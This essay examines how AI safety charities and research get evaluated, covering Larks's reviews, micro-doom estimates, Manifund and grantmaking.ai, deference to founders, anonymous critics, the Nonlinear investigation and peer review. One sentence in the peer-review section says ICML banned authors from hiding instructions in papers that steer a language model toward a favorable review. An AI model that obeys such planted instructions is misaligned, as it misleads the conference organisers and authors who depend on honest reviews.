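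Larks was less frank about bad research. He thought many weak papers were appearing and that the field's custom of ignoring them wasted people's time. More than once he had learned only by chance that someone he respected had a low opinion of work he admired. But he said he was averse to conflict and would largely keep to this "non-aggression convention". As a result, when he left out a paper, readers could not tell whether he had missed it or disliked it.

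By 2021 he also had many conflicts of interest, although he had previously criticized others for being lax about theirs. Another ethical constraint prevented him from disclosing them all, so he told readers to assume that he might have a conflict with any organization in the review. The warning was honest, but it didn't help readers decide which verdicts to discount more than others. He did not explain how the conflicts had arisen, though spending six years reviewing such a small field may make it hard to remain an outsider.

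Larks ended the review with his own donation decision, written in a simple cipher called rot13 so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. He wrote that, because of his conflicts, the choice was not a recommendation. He was giving to the LTFF, whose public disclosure he called weak that year, but he wrote that what it had told him privately was adequate. This was an awkward basis for the most important choice in the review, because he distrusted inside information.

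Larks also had evidence from asking organizations which group, other than themselves, they would most like to see funded. The LTFF won easily. He acknowledged that the question favored well-known and socially central groups, and that some respondents might hope for an LTFF grant, though he thought this mattered little. Donors who followed his advice would still have been relying on a private briefing and a poll of insiders.

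Larks did not publish a 2022 edition of the reviews, and explained why in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, an EA Forum discussion started by Eevee (2023). He wrote that the reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", and that he never knew how many people they helped. They got plenty of upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Some donors told him they had benefited, occasionally years later. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Larks heard about only long afterwards.

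### Why nobody took over

Eevee asked about all projects meant to protect the long-term future, including AI safety. Ozzie Gooen gave the longest list of reasons, including that a few funders supplied most of the money, whereas GiveWell serves many smaller donors. Another participant guessed that the top fifth of organizations would get funding anyway, so a recommendation would change little.

Trazzi (2025) asked the question again two years later in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, and the small audience was still one explanation. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, thought there were probably far fewer small and medium-sized donors who would respond to such estimates.

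This explanation has become weaker since Anthropic went public. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of the company's 5,300 employees will become millionaires, although many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The richest of them may never look for a public evaluator, because Longview Philanthropy already advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. The lack of an evaluator may also have kept the audience small. One participant in the 2023 discussion gave that lack as a reason for not donating to such causes at all.

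Others thought the work was impossible to measure. One participant wrote that work on the long-term future has no concrete feedback loops. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, replied that projects have earlier steps that can be tested. For example, his own group could check how well it detected known viruses in genetic sequencing data. The first participant answered that linking such results to a lower risk of human extinction takes several more guesses. Both points are right, but they explain only why nobody can match GiveWell's precision. Grantmakers decide what to fund despite the same uncertainty, so an evaluator could publish judgements as good as theirs.

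The field also changes quickly. Zabel pointed out that one study GiveWell uses took eight years, while a line of AI research can go in and out of fashion within a few years. A careful review might be out of date by the time a donor read it.

Social ties are a better explanation for the lack of public judgements. Gooen wrote that people in the field are fairly friendly with one another and that candid evaluation is missing. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, wrote in 2025 that people share impressions by word of mouth and that publishing criticism in a tight-knit field takes a thick skin. Larks kept silent about weak papers even though he was anonymous and unpaid, which is direct evidence for this explanation.

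Chen also thought that Open Philanthropy and Longview had little incentive to publish their analyses, because their own donors would give them money either way and publication would expose them to criticism. Emre Kaplan gave a more cynical explanation in the 2023 discussion. He argued that charity evaluators exist to challenge the status quo, and that effective altruists felt no need to challenge a field they already "owned".

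Gooen guessed that the people best able to do the work preferred jobs at Open Philanthropy or in research. Joel Becker had taken early steps toward starting an evaluator and found that a lack of interest from funders was blocking him. The next day, Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the LTFF, wrote that he would love to fund one if he thought it would be executed well. Perhaps money was available for the right person, but candidates could not count on it. Another participant doubted that money was the problem, because the anonymous critics then reviewing AI safety groups seemed to lack time and anonymity rather than money.

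### What a number depends on

Larsen thought donors deserved better than "just trust us" and suggested rough estimates in micro-dooms. One micro-doom is a reduction of one in a million in the probability of an existential catastrophe. He gave two quick examples, which he himself called terrible:

- A campaign for a law on training the most advanced AI systems might have a 4 percent chance of success and reduce the risk by one percentage point if it succeeded. Multiplying the two gives 0.0004, or 400 micro-dooms.
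- The field might have solved 1 percent of the alignment problem in 3,000 person-years, and a full solution might be half of what humanity needs to survive. An average year of research is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000, or about 1.6 micro-dooms.

Larsen warned that the law could also do harm, for example if industry captured the new regulator, and that the law's effect might then be −5 percentage points instead of +1. The campaign's expected value is negative if the chance of capture is more than one in six. People using the same formula could therefore disagree about whether to fund the campaign, depending on how much they trust regulators.

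*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses three simple models to estimate the value of one more career in the field. They give 10, 49 and, on average, 286 micro-dooms averted. In the third model, a tenth of the people do 90 percent of the good, but this doesn't affect the average, which is an assumed total risk reduction of 10 percentage points divided by a workforce of 350. With an assumed reduction of one point, the average would be 29.

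If a hypothetical organization spent $2 million on a technique for controlling AI systems, two careful reviewers could read the same papers, agree on their quality, and still reach very different conclusions.

| Estimate | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a leading AI company uses the technique | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that it prevents a catastrophe if used | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Share of the credit due to this organization | 10% | 2% |
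| Micro-dooms averted | 100 | 1 |
| Cost per micro-doom | $20,000 | $2 million |

The reviewers differ by a factor of four or five on each question, which is normal for guesses of this kind, but the differences multiply to a factor of 100. If another charity could avert a micro-doom for $200,000, Reviewer A would fund this organization and Reviewer B would fund the other charity.

Bias can enter in the same way. Suppose Reviewer B is a friend of the founder and raises each guess by half. None of the new figures (7.5, 0.15 and 3 percent) looks suspicious, but together they lower the cost from $2 million to about $590,000 per micro-doom. Even a reader who knew about the friendship would not know which guess to correct, or by how much.

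Comparing the result with GiveWell's charities doesn't help much, because an evaluator using that benchmark would recommend almost every AI safety charity. One micro-doom corresponds to about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, so *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* values it at $40 million, using GiveWell's rough cost of $5,000 per life saved. Even Reviewer B's figure is 20 times better than that. One commenter objected that GiveWell doesn't take such estimates literally even in global health, where they are much easier to check.

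The numbers still have some use because they show exactly where the two reviewers disagree, and a donor can replace any guess with a different one. If two organizations are working on the same technique, the first two rows of the table are the same for both, so the reviewers might agree on which is the better value even if their estimates for each differ a hundredfold. The AI researcher Neel Nanda similarly suggested in reply to Trazzi that an evaluator could state a set of assumptions and then estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true.

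### Manifund's attempts in 2025

For *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, Lydia Nottingham (2025) spent about 20 hours over a week trying to estimate what extra donations to AI safety nonprofits would achieve. She could not cover the more than 50 organizations she knew of, so she concentrated on those trying to make superintelligent AI safe rather than those that test models or campaign for rules. She thought outsiders found work on making superintelligent AI safe harder to understand and other funders neglected it.

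That left 13 nonprofits. Seven were not publicly asking for donations: Redwood Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a center at RAND, the Alignment Research Center, Transluce and Timaeus. The other six were the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. For each nonprofit, Nottingham recorded whether it accepted donations online, whether it was seeking them, whether it was on Manifund and whether it had fewer than ten staff. She did not estimate any organization's cost-effectiveness and wrote that she was "pretty unsure" how to rank the six.

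One obstacle was adverse selection. Suppose 10 of 20 projects are good, and the large funders support 8 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. A small donor then chooses among 2 good projects and 8 bad ones. If the funders published their reasons, the donor could tell which projects the funders thought were bad and which were too small for them or had never applied. But Nottingham could not find out why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus and not others on her list. The director of another group, which Open Philanthropy had turned down, claimed not to know its criteria either.

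Nottingham asked whether Manifund could play GiveWell's role. Manifund had an interest in the answer, since five of the six groups had sought money on its platform, and Chen had commented on her draft. Soon afterwards she, Chen and another colleague built a tool that *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) presents as an AI grant evaluator. It searches the web for evidence on each criterion the user chooses, and a language model combines the results into a score from 0 to 10. Chen's version emphasized the quality of the team, while Nottingham wanted hers to account for what else the team could be doing. Choosing the criteria is a judgement, and the tool also made plain mistakes. When one commenter tested it on an applicant he knew, it deducted points for missing information about the team, although that information was available.

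Chen and a Manifund colleague did publish some cost-effectiveness figures that September, for people who make videos about AI safety. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) multiplied the minutes people had watched by ratings for the audience, the message's clarity and its agreement with the evaluator's values, then divided by cost. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 unadjusted minutes for a dollar.

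One of the video makers was Michaël Trazzi, who had asked about an AI safety GiveWell a week earlier. His score in the ranking was 18 minutes per dollar, but he calculated 389. He thought the evaluators had underestimated his viewing figures by a factor of ten and overestimated his costs, which he put at $8,000. Marcus Abramovitch, the lead author, estimated the costs at $26,000 because he included the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid. With Trazzi's viewing figures and Abramovitch's costs, the score would be about 120.

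This dispute was only partly about facts. Whether to count unpaid work is a choice about method, and Abramovitch had good reason to count it, since otherwise people could look efficient by not paying themselves for a while. They also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch had rated Trazzi's short clips 0.1 overall, while Trazzi rated them 1.0, which would raise any of these scores tenfold. A few days later, in *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, Trazzi proposed also counting how often viewers took action. This would have put first a creator whom the ranking had left out, and whose video had led to more than 2,000 emails to politicians. The results depended heavily on who did the evaluation, even though video views are among the easiest things in AI safety to count.

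The evaluators also had a financial tie. The newsletter version opens by explaining that videos are among Manifund's most popular projects, that Manifund might fund more of them, and that Abramovitch helps distribute its money. The EA Forum version leaves out that introduction. Trazzi also had a Manifund grant. The low score for a Manifund grantee suggests that Chen and Abramovitch weren't simply promoting their own grants. They had planned to cover other media and eventually research, but in April 2026 Chen said that Manifund had no more analyses of this kind on the way.

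### A public database with a grant round

The closest thing to a new evaluator is grantmaking.ai. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes it as a public database of AI safety projects with reviews attached, a mixture of GiveWell and the company directory Crunchbase. It is meant to let a donor with $500,000 quickly find about 15 projects that several trusted reviewers recommend and that still need money. Chen is an adviser. The team had not decided how to handle negative comments, which could be informative but might also hurt people. One option was to show them only to verified funders, which would leave small donors seeing only the positive comments.

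The platform began with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) names the funder as Anton Makiievskyi, who had also brought the team together. The three reviewers were Abramovitch; Gavin Leech, who co-founded a research firm; and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Kidd is a well-informed judge because he knows many young researchers through this work, but some applicants could be people he has trained.

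By early August, the account on Manifund showed 18 completed grants worth $557,800 and eight more on offer. Comments on the page name the recommending reviewer for seven of the 26, and in six cases it was Leech alone. This is more than the LTFF or Coefficient Giving usually publishes about who favored a grant, and it would let someone check each reviewer's record in a few years.

Reviewers could see one another's scores. One reader suggested first collecting each reviewer's opinion privately, to keep reviewers from deferring to the earliest comments or to someone famous. Matt Brooks, the lead developer, replied that the team had considered this and decided against it for the first round.

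Even if this works well, grantmaking.ai assesses projects that have asked for money and agreed to appear. Organizations can ask to stay out of the database. An independent evaluator would also have to assess large, well-funded groups that don't want to take part.

### Who could pay for an evaluator

The large funders could easily afford to fund an independent evaluator, but it would then be judging their grantees, and indirectly their own choices, while hoping they would renew its funding. A finding like Larks's on the Open Philanthropy fellowship would be uncomfortable to publish. Several funders could reduce the problem by jointly paying for five years in advance, so that no single funder could end the work over a bad review, though the evaluator's staff might still want jobs with those funders later.

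An evaluator funded by many small donors would depend less on any one of them, but anyone could read its public reports without paying. Suppose it costs $400,000 a year to run and guides $5 million in donations. Covering its costs would take 8 percent of that money, and contributors would have to give a larger share if some readers paid nothing. The new donors at Anthropic could easily fund it, but an evaluator that depended on them might hesitate to recommend a group that campaigns against the company.

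If the assessed charities paid for their evaluations, the money would come from the groups with the most to gain from a good rating. Credit-rating agencies work this way, and an issuer can switch to an agency that rates it more favorably. A flat fee paid before the review would remove the most direct incentive to inflate ratings, but the evaluator would still want the charity to return the next year, and groups with only a few staff might not be able to pay. Charities have some leverage even over an unpaid reviewer because they control the information the reviewer needs. Larks wrote in 2021 that some of the organizations he thought did the best research did not disclose enough for him to evaluate them.

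A retroactive prize pays for a review after its publication, so the payer cannot edit it or cancel it halfway. But the reviewer takes the financial risk and has a reason to guess what the judge will like. In a variant of this, grantmaking.ai set aside $100,000 for its best commenters to give to projects of their choice. A commenter who hopes to be chosen may avoid criticizing the platform's own reviewers. In 2023, Chen offered Larks either a retroactive bounty or a commission for reviews of 2022 and 2023. In 2025, Trazzi still described the 2021 edition of Larks's review as the last.

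## Deference to founders and the use of anonymous critics

People deciding where to donate or work in AI safety have no independent evaluator to consult, so they mostly rely on reputation. Critics inside the field complain that this protects founders and senior figures, because newcomers adopt their opinions without checking them and people who see faults keep quiet.

The longest statement of this complaint, at more than 20,000 words, is "Doing EA Better", which about ten members of the effective altruism movement posted anonymously on the EA Forum in January 2023. Most of them worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and most of the post's examples come from that field. They criticized the movement's hierarchy, its core beliefs, and how well those beliefs suit its donors.

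### The complaint about hierarchy

The ten critics argued that effective altruism has no official leader, but that a few people hold most of the power through money, board seats and friendships. They wrote that Open Philanthropy had paid for the launch or growth of almost every organization in the movement, and that six people, about a tenth of its staff, had come from one Oxford institute. Luke Muehlhauser left his job as MIRI's director in 2015 to join Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $500,000 less than two years later.

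The EA Forum also gives popular users more voting power, up to 16 times that of other users. If 13 readers each add one point to a comment and two popular users each subtract nine, its score is −5.

Most of these facts are easy to check, and they show that power is concentrated, but not that this led anyone to misjudge an organization. The critics did not accuse Muehlhauser of anything, and his move is a poor example of favoritism, given how unfavorable Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI was.

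The critics also thought the movement treats intelligence as a single scale and trusts whoever ranks highest on it, even on unrelated subjects. Their example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Interviewers asked him about AI safety and theories of history, although he was known only for making money in cryptocurrency.

After FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people who had missed the threat to their own fund were unlikely to be good at predicting threats to humanity. One commenter on "Doing EA Better" replied by imagining a forecaster who predicts a flu pandemic. Badly wrong predictions about earlier pandemics would be a strong reason to ignore the forecaster, mistakes in a statistics paper would be a weaker one, and a bad record at video games would hardly matter. The commenter thought that missing the fraud at FTX was like the mistakes in the statistics paper.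 This seems right for predictions about AI, but missing the fraud is stronger evidence about grantmaking ability, because vetting people and their finances is part of a grantmaker's job.

### The complaint about core beliefs

According to the ten critics, people who call someone "value-aligned" usually mean that the person accepts a package of views, including utilitarian ethics, reasoning with explicit probabilities and a particular approach to existential risk, and not just that the person wants to do the most good. They wrote that the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as a proposal to rate some program 12 percent higher, but that "deep" criticism, which questions these views or prominent people, puts the critic's career at risk.

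They gave two main examples. In the first, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticizing the movement's approach to existential risk. By the critics' account, they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and senior figures tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. In the second, someone submitted a warning about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires to a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The writer used a pseudonym to protect their career, and the entry did not win a prize.

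The pressure on Cremer and Kemp is serious evidence, partly because they described it publicly themselves. The contest is much weaker evidence, since most entries in any contest win nothing. The contest also counts somewhat against the critics, because the movement offered prizes for criticism of itself. Open Philanthropy had likewise commissioned the unfavorable reviews of MIRI.

John Halstead, who had written about climate risk for the movement, replied that it had rejected many of the critics' proposals for good reasons and that adopting them would make it much like ordinary left-wing environmentalism. The critics said there would naturally be few examples of work that fear had suppressed, because frightened people don't publish.

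This answer is logical, but it makes their claim hard to test, because there would be just as little deep criticism if most people had no deep objections. An anonymous survey could help settle the question by asking people what they think of the movement's main beliefs and organizations, and whether they have ever said so in public. If many had serious objections they had never posted, fear would be a more likely explanation. Neither side offered such a survey.

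### The complaint about donors' interests

The ten critics wrote that the movement's priorities "align suspiciously well" with the interests of technology billionaires. Most of its money had come from Facebook and cryptocurrency fortunes. The movement favored technical solutions, seldom supported bans on projects to build general AI, and paid less attention to climate change, which mainly threatens poor countries. The critics accepted that the alignment might be a coincidence. They also pointed out that the same priorities suited people like themselves, whom the movement paid to work on problems they found interesting.

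This is the weakest of the three complaints. Donors choose causes they already believe in, so recipients can agree with a donor without having changed their minds for money. To show influence, the critics would have needed an organization that changed its position after receiving a grant, or two similar applicants who got different funding decisions because of their views.

### When deference makes sense

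Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked whether the field had made any big mistakes. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of the interviews, reports no consensus, but eight called the field too insular and four said people in it did not think enough for themselves. Alex Turner complained of "hero worship" of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Nick Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realizing it. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that AI safety had become a major voice in policy, so mistakes by a few thinkers could now do more damage.

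McLean's question was so open that the other 13 experts may or may not agree about deference. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* pointed out that the interviews can't show whether any of these complaints is a majority view. Another commenter agreed only slightly about deference and noted that Turner often disagrees with other safety researchers.

A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* objected that the 17 experts were close to Open Philanthropy, as grantees or allies. If so, their complaint about insularity is more credible, since it is partly a complaint about themselves, but outsiders might have had different complaints. The experts also disagreed with one another a good deal. Three thought it was a mistake to call for a pause in AI development and one supported a pause. Four found some of the field's public voices too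 extreme or weird, while David Krueger thought people were too scared of alarming language. Such disagreement would be surprising if everyone simply repeated the founders' views.

Some deference is reasonable, because someone new to alignment research can't check every argument before choosing a project, and a person who has studied the subject for ten years will usually know better. But the group can be worse off if all its newcomers defer.

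Suppose a founder is right about 70 percent of questions and each newcomer about 55 percent. Any one newcomer does better by copying the founder. If 101 newcomers make up their own minds independently and take a vote, however, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If they all copy the founder, the group is right only 70 percent of the time, and 102 people seem to agree when only one has done the thinking. (These figures are invented, and any shared biases would make the advantage of voting smaller.)

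Newcomers can follow a founder's advice and still avoid much of this problem if they say which of their opinions they have checked for themselves. A grantmaker who asks ten people about an organization would then know how many of the answers were independent.

### What people are afraid to say

In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, Ozzie Gooen, who works on evaluating projects meant to protect the long-term future, reports that people seemed particularly nervous about criticizing funders and top leaders. The funders' opinions seem highly correlated, so upsetting one can feel like getting a lifetime ban from almost every senior position. Gooen had done some grantmaking and knew many of the funders personally, but they still made him nervous.

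Gooen asked whether an employee would think an honest criticism was worth even a 3 percent chance that a manager would resent it. The critic bears all of that risk, while most of the benefit goes to others. The people with the least to lose therefore criticize most loudly, and he thought they also tended to be less well informed.

Funders are also reluctant to criticize organizations in public. Gooen had very rarely seen one do it, partly because a powerful person who criticizes a small group looks like a bully. Funders can still act privately, and Gooen considered this combination catastrophic for trust because a grantee can lose its funding without first hearing a complaint.

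Gooen noted that people in the field have close social ties, whereas in global health, GiveWell's founders were not friends with the people running the charities they assessed. Even so, he saw many candid arguments about research directions in AI safety. One commenter suggested that critics of global health work can focus on the evidence, while criticism of work on the long-term future is more often about particular people and how well they run a project.

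Gooen relied on anecdotes, introspection and management books. One early reader of his draft did not believe that discomfort was a problem, but a commenter replied that powerful people are badly placed to judge this. A funder's colleagues may feel free to object because they mostly agree with the funder, who then concludes that everyone else feels free too. The commenter knew many people who doubted the case for prioritizing the long-term future but had decided it was unwise to say so. *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism* gives a similar first-hand account, in which the writer stopped suggesting improvements because someone would interpret any suggestion as sabotage.

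Other people have had better experiences. The Ineffective Altruism blogger told Gooen that the movement regularly invited them to speak because of their criticisms and was more tolerant of critics than many other communities they belonged to, though they had still been frightened at times. Another commenter thought that AI safety researchers mostly ignored criticism, and cited posts by a well-qualified researcher that had drawn one or two serious replies.

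McLean's interviews also show that senior people will criticize the field under their own names. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that AI safety's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, criticized the secrecy of researchers at MIRI, which Open Philanthropy funded. But McLean does not report any of the experts criticizing a funder by name. This fits what Gooen heard, although McLean did not ask about funders specifically.

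Some people also keep quiet because of a contract. Experts in McLean's study mentioned that researchers at AI companies accept limits on what they can say about their employers, sometimes for life.

Harsh criticism is common enough on these forums that leaders already find it stressful to post, and one forum member warned that simply urging people to criticize more could drive leaders away. The same person thought that members were less deferential than they appeared in public.

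### What anonymity protects and what it hides

Anonymity lets people criticize organizations that share their funders. In 2023 a small group calling itself Omega published anonymous critiques of Redwood Research and Conjecture, an AI safety company, and said that signing them would be professionally unwise. It chose organizations that received more than $10 million a year and had little outside evaluation.

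"Doing EA Better" gave a similar reason. Most of its writers had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding.

Anonymity also hid the ten critics' conflicts of interest. They recommended that the movement's institutions offer known critics a year of funding and pay people, including former members, to look for flaws in the movement's ideas. They admitted that a couple of them had left the movement disappointed or been pushed out, so some might have qualified for this work. The admission was useful, but readers still could not tell whether any of the ten had lost a grant to an organization they criticized, or which proposals would benefit them personally.

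Anonymity also makes claims harder to check. The ten critics wrote that some of their points came from personal experience, and they offered further details only if these would not identify them. But an insider's most valuable evidence is often something only a few people saw. If a critic describes a meeting that five people attended, readers can narrow the critic's identity to those five. To stay anonymous, the critic has to leave out the date, the names and the exact words, which readers would need to check the claim.

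Readers can't easily count anonymous critics either. The ten said they had reached most of their conclusions independently before discovering that they agreed. If true, this would make their agreement fairly strong evidence, but nobody outside the group could confirm the claim or tell whether any of the ten had also written other anonymous critiques.

A critic's identity matters little when the evidence is public. Readers can check a claim about the EA Forum's voting rules or a mistake in a proof for themselves, even if the critic is anonymous or a rival. Anonymity weakens a criticism most when readers have to take the critic's word, as they usually do when the subject is how an organization treats its staff.

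A trusted intermediary could learn the critics' names, check their ties and publish their evidence without identifying them. Open Philanthropy, for example, knew who had reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, although the public did not. But a critic who fears a funder can hardly use that funder as the intermediary. The ten critics proposed a separate foundation with a guaranteed budget for investigative journalism about the movement. No such foundation investigated the complaints about Nonlinear later that year.

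### The Nonlinear investigation

Nonlinear was a small organization that incubated AI safety projects and ran several others. Two former employees had complained about it privately but feared retaliation if they spoke publicly. Ben Pace managed a shared office for Lightcone Infrastructure. He heard some of these complaints in early 2023, when two of Nonlinear's founders applied to visit the office, and he began to investigate.

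Pace told readers that he had mostly searched for negative information. His employer, Lightcone, ran LessWrong, one of the two forums where his findings appeared. Both Lightcone and Nonlinear had received money from SFF.

The best argument for publishing the complaints was that they were already affecting Nonlinear, which couldn't answer accusations it hadn't seen. The former employees had taken their complaints to the Centre for Effective Altruism and asked it not to tell Nonlinear. The centre then stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences.

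Pace interviewed 10 to 15 people. He later put his own time at 320 hours, and Habryka, who runs Lightcone, estimated that its staff had spent more than 1,000 hours in total. Nonlinear had much less time to respond:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About six months before publication | Pace began investigating |
| Less than a week before | Pace told Nonlinear that he planned to publish and sent a list of concerns |
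| About 60 hours before | He spoke with the founders for three hours, and they asked for a week to gather evidence |
| One day before | Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, read a draft and warned of errors, some of which Pace corrected |
| Two hours before | Greenberg sent messages disputing another claim, and Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text |
| About three months after | Nonlinear published its full reply |

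Pace had agreed on the date with his sources, and Lightcone refused to delay. *Places I think people messed up and where improvement is needed* quotes one defense of this decision, which was that the sources would be safer once the dispute was public because they could then ask for help more easily. Emerson Spartz, one of Nonlinear's founders, wrote that it was "inexcusable to not give us a bit of time" and threatened to sue for libel. Many readers took the threat as further evidence against Nonlinear, but an organization that believed it was about to be libeled might well have made the same threat.

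*Nonlinear's Evidence* says that Nonlinear told Pace it had proof against one of the claims, and that he refused to look at it before publishing. Pace answered that he would compare his statements with Nonlinear's and acknowledge any that were wrong. He also thanked Nonlinear for not revealing his sources' names. Nonlinear, which the sources feared, knew who they were, so their pseudonyms had protected them only from public attention.

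An extra week would have lengthened a six-month investigation by about 4 percent. Lightcone had some reason to worry about further delays, since Nonlinear eventually took three months to reply in full. But Pace could have published on schedule and left out the disputed claims until he had seen the documents. That would have protected the sources from a week of pressure and given Nonlinear a fairer chance to respond.

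Pace and his critics also disagreed about how sure someone should be before publishing an accusation. Pace said he was more likely to publish a terrible accusation with a stated probability of 25 percent than to wait until he was about 90 percent sure. If his probabilities were accurate, three out of four accusations published at 25 percent would be false. An employer who hears about one of these accusations secondhand may not know the probability Pace gave it.

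After publication, Pace paid the two sources $5,000 each and disclosed the payments. Journalists generally avoid paying sources because payment gives them a reason to exaggerate, though this matters less if the sources did not expect money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers, as people pointed out in the argument that followed, but only when their information leads to an enforcement action with more than $1 million in penalties, so officials have tested the claims first. Pace, by contrast, paid before Nonlinear had given its full reply.

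In December 2023, a law student with no previous connection to either side published a long criticism of the process. The student and Habryka wrote a hypothetical version of the case, and the student asked three journalists about it. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication. Jesse Singal thought the decision depended on how well the accused could support their objections, and Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* warned against promising sources a date in advance. The student disclosed being employed by Herzog and Singal.

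Habryka replied that most of the alleged errors were not errors and that the student should have waited for Pace's response. He recognized that this might seem inconsistent with his defense of Pace for not waiting for Nonlinear.

With no neutral investigator, some readers judged the investigation by the reputation of the person who did it. One vouched for Pace as a well-established member of the Berkeley community and said they would have trusted the same post much less from a journalist they didn't know. Nonlinear's founders could not expect an impartial hearing from readers who reasoned this way.

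The community had handled an earlier dispute better. After organizers banned a man from a meetup, one organizer agreed to accept the result of an investigation by other members. The rules required the investigators to tell the man promptly about each allegation and let him present evidence and propose witnesses. At his request, they left the allegations they could not substantiate out of their report.

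## Research published outside peer review

A research paper contains much of its own evidence, so a stranger can in principle judge it without knowing who wrote it, whereas readers of the accusations against Nonlinear had to decide which witnesses to believe. Most sciences use peer review to judge papers. A journal or conference sends the paper to a few specialists who did not work on it, and they recommend whether to publish it and what to fix first. AI safety organizations publish much of their research without this step, so their standing depends more on how colleagues react to it.

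### How work reaches its readers

Safety researchers often post early results on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. They may post a more finished version on arXiv, a public server for preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. Researchers throughout machine learning use arXiv, often while they wait for a conference's decision on their paper. Some safety researchers never submit their work anywhere else.

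The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Transformer reported that new members must first gain "significant trust" from existing ones, which they can do by posting a lot of good alignment writing on LessWrong. Current members decide what counts as good writing. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, so a professor who publishes only at conferences would have trouble getting in.

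The membership rule matters most when members judge research. When some users proposed that the forum host a review of the best alignment work of 2018, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the forum did not represent the field. The researcher counted only two people from that center, one from an OpenAI safety team of more than ten, and one from DeepMind who could reasonably be called part of the forum. The researcher expected members who favored MIRI's approach to rate other groups' work by standards those groups rejected, and feared that newcomers would trust an official-looking ranking.

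Another participant saw no harm in a community recommending good outside papers to its members, and thought that people who disagreed should post counterarguments. This is a reasonable defense of recommending papers, but it works less well for ranking them, because readers see a ranking without the reasons for it and may take it for the view of the whole field. The forum's membership has presumably changed since then, so the count is evidence of how such a review can go wrong, but not of who takes part today.

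### Why researchers skip journals and conferences

The most common reason for publishing outside peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing.

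Reviewing in computer science is also often poor. It is unpaid and difficult, and overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do it. Authors gain little from waiting three months for a review written that way. ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned this use of ChatGPT and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that would lead a language model to write a favorable review.

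David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said safety researchers outside academia usually told him they didn't publish in machine learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy with other things. The first reason is a good one if a paper is only meant to inform colleagues. But peer review also exposes a paper to people who aren't colleagues, and researchers who talk only to their collaborators need that exposure more than most. In 2016, for example, an academic reviewer found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs.

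Forum discussion can be better than conference review. Transformer described it as detailed, quick and conducted in good faith to a degree that is rare in traditional venues. Its main weakness is that nobody has to take part. A conference assigns reviewers to every paper, including dull ones and ones by unknown authors, while forum users comment on what interests them. Authors can also ignore forum comments, but they have to satisfy reviewers to get published at a conference.

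Transformer's main example of the drawbacks is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations a neural network performs internally. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to the field ignored mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics had joined anyway because students needed advisors, funders needed grant recipients and "there is free pizza". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

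Outside reviewers are well placed to catch reinvention because they know the older literature. Hendrycks's complaint is harder to assess. He runs an organization with different research priorities and competes for some of the same money, and a topic might be popular because it is promising. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the research Transformer criticized. That gives Transformer a reason to be gentle, so readers can take its criticisms seriously and be more cautious about its reassurance that people mostly handle conflicts between AI companies and safety researchers in good faith.

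### Studies of how closed the field is

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the culture of AI safety in an ethnography, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They looked at forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and community-building through forums and career advice. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, building community and producing research reinforce each other. A student might find the forums while looking for like-minded people, choose a career on their advice, and later read and write the safety papers posted there.

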